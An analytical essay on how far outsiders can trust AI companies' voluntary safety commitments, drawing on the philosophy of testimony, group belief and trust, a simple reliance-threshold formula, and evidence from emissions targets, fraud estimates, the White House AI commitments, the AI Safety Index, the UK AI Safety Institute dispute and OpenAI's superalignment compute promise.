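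People who favour voluntary policies can accept much of this. *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* defends these policies as a step towards effective regulation but concedes that voluntary commitments are unlikely to receive adequate oversight.

### Whether a hearer needs a reason to believe

Philosophers have long disagreed about who bears the burden of proof when one person tells another something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main positions. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid and, more recently, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason, called a defeater, to think it false or unlikely. Elizabeth Fricker holds that we also need positive reasons to think the speaker reliable on this occasion, and that these reasons must not ultimately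 rest on other people's word.

Fricker's main worry is gullibility. Someone who reads a claim by an anonymous blogger may have no reason to doubt it, but believing it on that basis would be irresponsible. Her opponents give the example of a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller knows nothing about the stranger, yet it seems reasonable to believe the answer. They also say that small children could learn nothing from their parents if they first had to establish that their parents were reliable. Fricker replies that only adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told.

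Suppose an AI company says it delayed a launch for safety, but an outsider suspects the real reason was a shortage of chips. On Fricker's view, the outsider should not believe the company unless he has grounds to think it is reliable about its own reasons. A good record of meeting launch dates wouldn't be enough, because a punctual company can still misdescribe its motives.

On Reid's view, the outsider may believe the company unless he has good reason to doubt it. The company's interest in looking responsible is a weak reason on its own, just as a job applicant's interest in claiming a degree doesn't make it unlikely that she has one. He would have a much stronger reason if the company had given a false explanation for an earlier delay. But Reid thought people could rely on each other because they are naturally disposed to tell the truth, and it isn't obvious that this disposition extends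 to a press release that lawyers and marketing staff have drafted for effect.

Reid's followers and Fricker would largely agree that outsiders should not take the word of a company that has already misdescribed its reasons. They differ more over a new company with no record. Reid's followers could believe it, provided they stayed alert to signs of trouble, whereas Fricker would ask what reason they had to think it reliable. Neither view does much to support a claim that the company is lying, because an outsider who lacks grounds to believe a press release may also lack grounds to think it false.

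The dispute is about statements of fact, such as "we tested the model" or "we delayed it for safety". A promise to test the next model is partly a statement of what the company now intends, but keeping it also depends on decisions the company has not yet made. One can believe that the company means to keep its promise and still expect it to give way under pressure.

### What a company believes and when it lies

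Companies complicate the dispute because the person who speaks for a company often does not know whether the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a United Nations commission that reported on population changes in North, Central and South America. Each member had worked on only part of the report, so no member believed the combined claim until the report came out. A safety report compiled by several teams could likewise contain a false claim without anyone having lied.

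The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a hearer's justification for believing a group depends on how reliable its statement is. So it matters how a company produces its statements. Announcements that the testing team reads and can block deserve more belief than ones the marketing team writes from memory, even if everyone on both teams is honest.

Accusing a company of lying also requires a judgment about what it believed. Dunn's *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's book of the same name, begins with the claim that Philip Morris International lied about the safety of cigarettes. A liar must at least state something while believing it to be false, so if the claim is true, a tobacco company must be able to have beliefs. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, likewise reads Lackey as saying that we must judge what groups know and believe to hold them accountable.

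Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a company to believe something. On one account, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept. Lackey objects that people can control what they accept, in an abstract for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company know that smoking kills but agree to adopt the position that it is safe. On the joint acceptance account, the company would then believe its advertisements and could not be lying, which seems absurd. Schwengerer (2022) argues in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that cases like this are not decisive. Hyska (2023) argues in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that Lackey's own theory may give groups another way to escape the charge of lying.

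An accuser doesn't have to settle this debate, but shouldn't assume that a company believes its official line. Finding one employee who knew better is also not enough to show that the company lied. Suppose Google's answer about Deep Think was wrong, which nobody has shown. Google's engineers would have known which model was running, but the press office might have repeated an old briefing in good faith. In that case, Google would have said something false through carelessness. The answer would be much closer to a lie if the people who approved it knew it was false, or found out afterwards and let it stand.

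### Distrust without a theory of motives

The philosopher Katherine Hawley holds that we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it, and that we distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. She rejects the many accounts that make trust depend on the other person's goodwill, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. If a man always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges how much he will eat, a colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but she doesn't trust him to feed her, because he has no commitment to do so.

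A company's public promise is a simple case of what Hawley calls a commitment, though she also counts many unspoken obligations. Lewendon-Evans, in *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of Hawley's book, explains that a commitment in Hawley's sense is not a psychological intention. A company is therefore committed to keeping its promise even if it never meant to keep it.

This makes distrust much easier to justify than default suspicion. A customer who distrusts a company's promise to publish safety reports has to know that the company made the promise and have reason to expect that it will break it, but she doesn't need an opinion about the company's motives. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) takes a similar approach to politicians, judging them mainly on what they are committed to and whether they do it, and less on whether they want to serve our interests.

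Hawley's account also limits what we can distrust people for. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* notes that it would be strange to say you distrust your friends because you don't rely on them to buy you champagne five days a week. By the same reasoning, a company that only hopes to publish its reports quickly has made no commitment for anyone to distrust. If a company withdraws a promise before acting against it, customers may have good reason to complain about the withdrawal and to distrust the company's other promises, but they can no longer distrust it to do what it had promised.

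Hawley herself doubted that we can trust groups, and thought we could describe our dealings with them as mere reliance. One of her reasons was that resentment and similar attitudes, which many philosophers think go with trust, do not properly apply to companies. Bennett takes this doubt seriously but replies that trust can consist in relying on someone because of their commitments and their capacity to act on them, and that organisations can have both. A corrupt politician who relies on weak courts to escape punishment does not trust them, because he is counting on them to fail. For a customer choosing a supplier, though, the distinction between trust and reliance matters little if she correctly judges how likely the company is to keep its promise.

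### How likely a promise must be to justify relying on it

How likely it has to be depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that the company will keep its promise, B her gain if she relies on it and the company keeps it, and L her loss if she relies on it and the company breaks it. She measures both against not relying on the promise at all. On average, relying on the promise is worth pB − (1 − p)L, so she should do it only if

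pB − (1 − p)L > 0

Adding (1 − p)L to both sides and collecting the terms in p gives

p(B + L) > L, and therefore p > L/(B + L)

Suppose an AI company promises to give six months' notice before it withdraws a model. A hospital could save some money by running its appointments on the model, but would face months of disruption if the model were withdrawn without notice. If its gain is 1 and its loss is 9, it should rely on the promise only if the chance that the company will keep it exceeds 90%. A newsletter that uses the model to suggest headlines might gain 4 and lose only 1, so its threshold is 20%. If both think there is a 70% chance that the company will keep its word, the newsletter should rely on the promise and the hospital should not.

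The hospital could also pay for a second supplier. Suppose that, after counting the cost of that supplier, this cuts the hospital's gain to 0.7 but limits its loss to 1.4. The threshold falls to 1.4/2.1, or about 67%, and the hospital can now use the model even though it trusts the company no more than before.

| Who would rely on the promise | Gain if kept | Loss if broken | Threshold | Rely on it at 70%? |
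|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 4 | 1 | 20% | Yes |
| Hospital | 1 | 9 | 90% | No |
| Hospital with a second supplier | 0.7 | 1.4 | 67% | Yes |

Motives affect the decision only by changing the probability that the company will keep its promise. Suppose the hospital's figure of 70% assumes an 80% chance that the company is sincere, and that it is 75% likely to keep the promise if it is sincere and 50% likely if it isn't. Proof that the company was sincere would raise the overall figure only to 75%, which is still too low for a hospital without a second supplier. A contract with a large enough penalty for failing to give notice could raise it to 95%, whatever the company's motives.

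When the possible loss is enormous, the threshold for trusting a company is higher than its record could ever meet. If well-placed trust gains 1 and misplaced trust loses 999, the threshold is 99.9%. AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and three years of conduct cannot establish that much certainty. A regulator facing such a loss should not rely on any company's word alone, however conscientious the company is.

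Anyone can use the formula to make any promise look worthless by choosing a large enough loss, so a critic who says that a broken promise would be catastrophic should give evidence for that too. Customers tend to count only their own losses, but a regulator should also count losses to people who never chose to rely on the company.

### How sure one must be to accuse a company of deceit

Publicly accusing a company of deceit is a different kind of decision, because a false accusation damages the company and its staff and makes the next accusation less credible. The accuser also has to estimate how likely it is that the company made a promise it did not mean or a statement it knew to be false.

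It can be very likely that a company broke a promise but much less likely that it made the promise in bad faith. Suppose a journalist is 95% sure that a company broke its testing promise, and thinks that if it did, there is a 30% chance that it never meant to keep it. The probability that the company both broke the promise and made it in bad faith is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29%. The journalist has good grounds to report the breach, which alone may be enough for a hospital to stop relying on the company. But on these figures the company probably did not make the promise in bad faith, so it would be reckless to print that it did.

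A high probability that a company was dishonest may not be enough to justify accusing it. Suppose a survey found that 80% of companies that broke a testing promise had never meant to keep it. A customer could sensibly use that figure when choosing a supplier. A newspaper that relied on it to call each such company a liar would be wrong about one in five, and would have no evidence of what any particular company's managers had intended. Most of us think that someone accused of dishonesty deserves evidence about their own case, much as a court would not convict a man of theft because most people in the building that night were thieves.

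The higher standard of proof protects companies from accusations but gives nobody a reason to rely on them. If someone complains that a report is missing, the company doesn't address the complaint by saying that no one has proved bad faith.

### What to demand of the company and of its accuser

A company that wants others to rely on its promises can reasonably bear most of the burden of showing that it keeps them, because it chose to make them and holds nearly all the records. When an act is disputed, outsiders can ask the company to publish what it did, when it did it, and how the promise was worded that day. If the company claims an exception, it should be able to show that the exception existed before the dispute. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, an independent auditor could examine it instead.

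It would be unreasonable to demand that a company prove its motives are pure, because no records could prove that. If the company doesn't supply records, others may stop relying on it, but they can't treat the missing records as an admission of guilt.

Anyone who accuses a company of breaking a promise should quote the promise, show that it was still in force and identify the act that violated it. An accusation of bad faith also requires evidence of what the responsible people knew or intended, such as internal messages or testimony from someone who was present when the decision was made. The accuser should also ask the company for its explanation and consider whether a change of mind or confusion would explain the facts equally well. Supporters who insist that the company acted in good faith need the same kind of evidence, because they are also making a claim about motives.

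In the dispute over Deep Think, Google could answer most of the questions by stating which model its users could use on which dates and by releasing its additional safety evaluations. The Midas Project has enough evidence to question Google's answer publicly, but not enough to call it a lie.

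## How often companies keep their public commitments

A hospital that wants to rely on an AI company's promise needs an estimate of how likely the company is to keep it. It can start with the record of other companies. Researchers have tracked what happened to promises about carbon emissions, chemical pollution and AI safety, and have estimated how often companies mislead their investors. Their figures measure different things, and most depend heavily on what the companies chose to publish.

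### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

A target to cut emissions by a certain year is easier to check than most promises because it has a number and a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They took the targets from CDP, which holds the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures, and included only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

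By 2021, 633 of the companies had reached their targets and 88 had missed them. The other 320 had stopped mentioning their targets without disclosing the outcome. The failure rate therefore depends on what one assumes about those 320.

| Assumption about the 320 silent companies | Calculation | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them reached their targets | 88/1,041 | 8% |
| Leave them out | 88/721 | 12% |
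| 63.2% of them missed | (88 + 202)/1,041 | 28% |
| All of them missed | (88 + 320)/1,041 | 39% |

Jiang and colleagues calculated the 63.2% figure from the emissions disclosed by silent companies that had promised to cut their total emissions. It is the share of these companies that would have missed their targets. The 28% in the table assumes that silent companies with other kinds of target did equally badly, which may be wrong. Still, 12% is almost certainly too low a failure rate for the whole group, and 39% is too high.

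When 2020 arrived, Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for that year in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Some companies revise a target by replacing it with a harder one and saying so before the deadline, while others, to avoid embarrassment, quietly drop a target they expect to miss. Jiang and colleagues think the silent group contains both kinds. Silent companies were more likely than successful ones to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they cut their emissions. The pandemic does not explain most of the silence, since only 15% of the silent companies went quiet in 2020.

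These numbers are also limited because the companies supplied the data themselves, and those that volunteer data to CDP may be more diligent than those that don't. Some of the targets were probably aspirations, so missing them broke no promise. Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it, which suggests that the companies that failed hadn't simply aimed higher.

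### Rewards for promising and penalties for failing

When companies announced these targets, media sentiment about their environmental conduct improved, as did their environmental scores from two rating agencies. Share prices showed no significant response.

When companies missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was lower scores from the rating agency MSCI for companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures to study, the researchers could have missed a small penalty, but they would probably have detected a large and consistent one.

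Few people seem to have known about the failures. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. Journalists covered the results of 48 successful companies, three failed ones and none of the silent ones.

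The three companies in the news for failing to keep their commitments, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 5.8% and FedEx's about 4.2% relative to what market movements would have predicted, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the coverage caused any of this. But if journalists learn of failures mainly from companies that admit them, the public will punish those companies and overlook the ones that hide their failures.

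A lack of bad press is weak evidence that a company keeps its commitments. A company that keeps more of its promises than a rival may still look worse if it publishes its failures and the rival doesn't.

### Estimating fraud that nobody has detected

Silence is a still bigger problem in estimating fraud, because the people who commit it try to hide it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate the hidden part. They started from a rule of probability:

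share committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

Court records and regulators' files show how many companies get caught. The chance of getting caught is harder to find, so the researchers used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate it.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke late that year, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists were also looking for similar scandals at other companies.

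Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so none of the companies could have behaved better because they expected the extra scrutiny. They then made two assumptions:

1. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies.
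2. After the scandal, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.

If both are true, any difference in how much fraud was found must be due to fraud that went undetected at the other companies. The researchers' figures imply that about 14% of former Andersen clients had to correct their published accounts for reasons other than clerical errors, against about 5% of other companies. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a detection rate of roughly a third. After combining these corrections with frauds that auditors had exposed, the researchers estimated a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

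Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies each year were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If 33% of such frauds come to light, about 10% of large companies were committing one each year, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

Two comparisons support the first assumption. Andersen's clients had shown no more signs of fraud than other companies between 1998 and 2000, and the two groups again had similar rates of exposure from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded. Andersen's own conviction is weak evidence against the assumption, because it was for obstructing justice and the Supreme Court overturned it. The second assumption is probably false, but correcting it would only raise the estimate, because any fraud that the scrutiny missed would add to the hidden total.

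A more serious weakness is that the researchers applied a detection rate for accounting misconduct to securities fraud in general, which includes failures to disclose other kinds of wrongdoing. In one case, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not telling them that its revenue depended on price fixing. The detection rate for securities fraud alone was 47%, which would lower the estimate to about 7%. Dyck and colleagues reply that the 47% is too high because new auditors had little chance of finding something like price fixing. Their argument is reasonable, but it means the headline figure depends partly on judgement.

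The estimate that 10% of companies commit fraud each year also relies on a loose definition of fraud. Companies settled the cases before a verdict, so no court established intent to deceive. Under a broader definition that counts every misstatement in the accounts except clerical errors, the estimate rises to 41%.

These figures don't measure how often companies break promises. Nor can we add up the yearly figures to conclude that half of all companies commit fraud within five years, because one fraud may last several years. Most misconduct stayed hidden even though the law required audits and punished deceit, so the known breaches of voluntary promises, which usually have no auditor, are likely to be an undercount. But we can't estimate the total for AI companies by multiplying their known breaches by three, because that ratio comes from American accounting around the time of Enron.

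### Whether outside monitoring helps

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers a test of whether companies keep promises when there is no penalty for breaking them. Lenox (2004) recounts in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry's trade association began the programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members promised to follow shared codes of environmental and safety management.

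Supporters of self-regulation programmes expected companies to improve because their peers were improving. Critics expected some companies to benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work it required. King and Lenox tested both predictions on Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They concluded that opportunism could overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

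Two years later, Lenox said that the whole chemical industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member company could therefore have reduced its pollution even if the programme had no effect. The promise can be credited only if members improved more than similar companies that had promised nothing.

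A defender of Responsible Care told the newspaper that the programme had since replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

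Jiang and colleagues found that companies in countries with a freer press were less likely to miss their emissions targets or go silent about them. Companies that received more coverage of their greenhouse gas emissions also reached their targets more often. But in countries where the law required environmental disclosure, companies reached their targets less often, mainly because they went silent about more of them.

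One explanation is that closer scrutiny makes an admitted failure more damaging, so companies prefer to drop the target. Another is that companies elsewhere exaggerate their successes because nobody checks. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, or show that a free press causes companies to keep their word. But they suggest that a monitor should follow each target to its deadline. Requiring companies to disclose their emissions achieves less if they can stop mentioning what they promised to do about them.

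### AI companies' commitments to the White House

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models can do, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they turned a promise about research on risks to society into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two of the researchers separately judged each of 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They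 agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%, and all the authors discussed the rest.

According to the published summary by Wang and colleagues, the companies satisfied about 52% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had been a signatory for only about five months, scored lowest at 13%. Anthropic scored 80%, one indicator fewer than OpenAI, so the difference is very weak evidence of which of the two keeps its promises better.

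A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence to show that the company had done what the indicator described, not that they found it had broken a commitment. A company could guard its model weights perfectly and still score zero if it published nothing about it. A company could also earn points by publishing a security policy that its staff ignore.

This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these companies hardly develop models, and the others may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. The average also depends on Palantir's score, which is zero in the paper's text but full marks in its table. Full marks would raise the average to 23%.

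Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish information, so a missing report is much closer to a breach. Companies averaged 64% on the public reporting indicators. To prove a breach, one would still have to show that the commitments covered the model. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and a later version only to models more powerful than the company's own best.

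High scores can mislead too. The average score for watermarking, or marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, was 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce sound or images. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to reward any constructive step because "protecting children" is too vague for them to judge how much would be enough.

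The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises, but the members also include some of the largest AI developers, which have more staff to write safety documents and more reason to publish them. The study also doesn't show how many of the companies' good practices began because of the promise. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

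### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more kinds of conduct. Its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

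| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

These grades reflect the reviewers' judgment of safety practices, not how often companies keep their promises. A company that promised nothing and did nothing would fail without breaking its word, and a company that kept all its promises might also fail if they were modest. The reviewers consider broken and weakened promises, including the retreat by four leading companies from earlier commitments to pause, but they also consider matters such as military contracts and scores on safety benchmarks.

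The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also helps a company's score directly, because reviewers get evidence they could not get elsewhere and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company could refuse to sign because it disagreed with the statement, and its refusal would then not be evidence about its reliability.

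The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. The institute's standpoint matters more for the letter grades than for the facts. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but reviewers with different views might weigh the same evidence differently. Anthropic's first place and Mistral's last place both depend partly on that weighting.

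Grades are also hard to compare between editions because the indicators can change. OpenAI fell from C+ to C after the winter 2025 edition, but the Future of Life Institute had meanwhile added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. The summer edition was apparently still the latest in early December 2026, when the institute featured it on its homepage.

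### Choosing a comparable group

Anyone who wants a base rate for an AI company's next promise now has several to choose from.

| Comparison group | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reported the outcome of their 2020 emissions target | Missed the target | 12% |
| All companies with a 2020 emissions target | Did not report success | 39% |
| Health care companies with such a target | Did not report success | 29% |
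| Materials companies with such a target | Did not report success | 49% |
| Large listed American companies, 1998–2005 | Estimated to be committing securities fraud in a given year | 10% |
| The 16 companies that made commitments to the White House | Indicators without sufficient public evidence | 48% |
| The six of them in the Frontier Model Forum | Indicators without sufficient public evidence | 26% |

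This is the reference-class problem. Every company belongs to many groups with different rates, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. Google, for example, is a large listed American company, a signatory of the White House commitments and a member of the Frontier Model Forum. A critic can cite the 48% rate and a supporter the 10% rate, and both can claim to be using the evidence.

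A narrower group is usually more similar to the case at hand, but it has fewer members. Suppose an AI company promises to stop developing a model if it proves too dangerous. The best comparison would be with other AI companies that made this promise and then reached the point where they had to stop. There are so few of these that one more case could change the rate completely. The emissions study covers over a thousand companies, but missing a carbon target may cost a company either more or less than halting its main product, and the reasons for missing it are likely to be different.

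In choosing a comparison group, similarity between promises often matters more than similarity between companies. A promise to publish a test report within 30 days resembles an emissions target because both have clear deadlines, although publishing is usually much cheaper than rebuilding factories. A promise to "empower" a safety team resembles the vaguer White House commitments, and even careful researchers disagreed about whether companies had kept those. It therefore makes sense to choose the group by what the promise costs to keep, how clearly the company worded it and who will check it, before looking at how often companies kept the promises in that group.

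When several comparison groups seem reasonable, one can try each and see whether the decision changes. For relying on a company's promise to make sense, the newsletter needed a 20% chance that the company would keep it, the hospital 90%, and the hospital with a second supplier 67%. Suppose the emissions figures are the best they have. Those figures put the rate of kept promises at 88% if silent companies are left out, 72% if 63.2% of the silent companies missed their targets, and 61% if all of them did. The newsletter should rely on the promise at all three rates, and the hospital at none of them. The hospital with a second supplier should rely on it at 88% or 72% but not at 61%, so only this hospital has much to gain from a better comparison.

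A company's own record should then move the estimate away from the group's average, and the next section explains by how much.

### Why missed promises do not measure hypocrisy

A company may miss a target because it never meant to meet it, because it was unable to, or because it changed its mind. Jiang and colleagues did not try to establish the motives, so the failure rates of 12% and 39% should not be read as the share of companies that were insincere.

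Hypocritical companies may also keep their commitments. A company that is about to close its oldest factory can announce a target that the closure will meet, praise itself for making a sacrifice, and still count among the 633 successes.

Suppose 12 of 100 companies miss their targets, and four of those 12 never intended to reach them. Suppose also that ten of the 88 successful companies chose targets that required no effort and then boasted about them. Then 14 of the 100 companies are hypocrites, and most of those 14 kept their promises. Under different assumptions, the number of hypocrites could be two or 50 with the same 12% failure rate.

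Of the 78 companies that missed their targets and whose reports the researchers found, 52 did not acknowledge the failure. They should have been more open, but they may still have meant to meet the targets when they set them.

To measure hypocrisy, researchers would need to sample both kept and broken promises and examine what managers wrote and spent before the outcome was known. The studies of emissions targets and White House commitments relied on company disclosures. The fraud estimate was based on lawsuits, regulators' files and corrected accounts, and the AI Safety Index used public material and a survey.

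## How far a broken commitment should change one's estimate

An observer has to establish that a company made a promise and broke it before asking what that reveals about the company. In 2024 critics accused leading AI companies of breaking a promise to the British government, and OpenAI of breaking one to its own safety researchers. The evidence for the second accusation is much better.

### The disputed promise to the UK's AI Safety Institute

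In November 2023 the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The following spring the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter, relying on a report by Politico, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before release and that only Google DeepMind had done so. The center called this "a strong signal" that AI companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

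It is not clear that the companies had promised to share anything. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government's press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, described a plan to test models before and after deployment.

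The statement from the meeting itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much vaguer. In it, the companies and governments recognise the importance of collaborating on tests and express a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice, but no company promises to hand over a model. The statement also makes governments responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". That gives some support to Meta's spokesperson, who argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. But the statement also set the institute the goal of being ready to assess models due for release in 2024, which suggests that somebody expected the companies to supply them.

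Other accounts of the promise disagree. On the day, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies had agreed to deepen access to future models before they went public, which is more specific than Sunak's speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* dates the commitment to before the summit and attributes it to only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reports that Sunak had already said in June that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer British researchers early access. There may well have been one or more private promises, but much of the public evidence goes back to Sunak, who had good reason to present the summit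 as a success.

When readers challenged the newsletter, its writer replied that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to say they had broken specific written commitments. The writer amended the first paragraph to attribute the announcement to Sunak, but kept the conclusion about a "strong signal", although the evidence for it was now weaker.

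The writer also argued that if the companies had promised nothing, they would have said so when journalists asked. The lack of a denial is some evidence of a promise, but a company still negotiating with a government has a reason not to contradict the prime minister in the press. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, neither admitted nor denied a promise when he called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

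In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* said that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The institute needed the companies' cooperation, so it might not have complained publicly even if it was disappointed. Still, its account suggests that the companies did not flatly refuse to cooperate.

The companies probably let people expect early access, and some had apparently not provided it by the spring of 2024. This is a good reason not to rely on informal understandings with them, but it does not establish a breach. The 60 British lawmakers who accused Google in 2025 of breaking a commitment over Gemini 2.5 Pro had a stronger case, because Google had promised in writing at an international summit to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, as Fortune noted. Google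 could dispute when the report was due, but not that it had promised one. Written promises matter more because, as Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, no rules required developers to share their models for evaluation.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The share applied to the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it acquired later.

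OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

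One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the chips secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, the source's three readings would require very different amounts.

| Reading of the promise | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years | Would 2 units in the first year be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 | No |
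| 5% every year | 5 | 20 | No |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, and the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2 | 20 | Yes |

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's compute at 1% to 2%. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage and a researcher's claim that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. Even if OpenAI's total compute had doubled since July 2023, 2% of it would be only 4% of the July 2023 total, still too little on either of the first two readings. On the third, OpenAI could keep its promise by providing almost nothing until 2026, but hardly anyone who read the announcement would have understood it that way.

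In July 2024, two months after OpenAI disbanded the team, a group of senators asked the company what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. If it was doing nothing, they wanted to know what percentage it did dedicate (letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) summarised as 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. It added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. OpenAI did not say how much computing it had dedicated so far.

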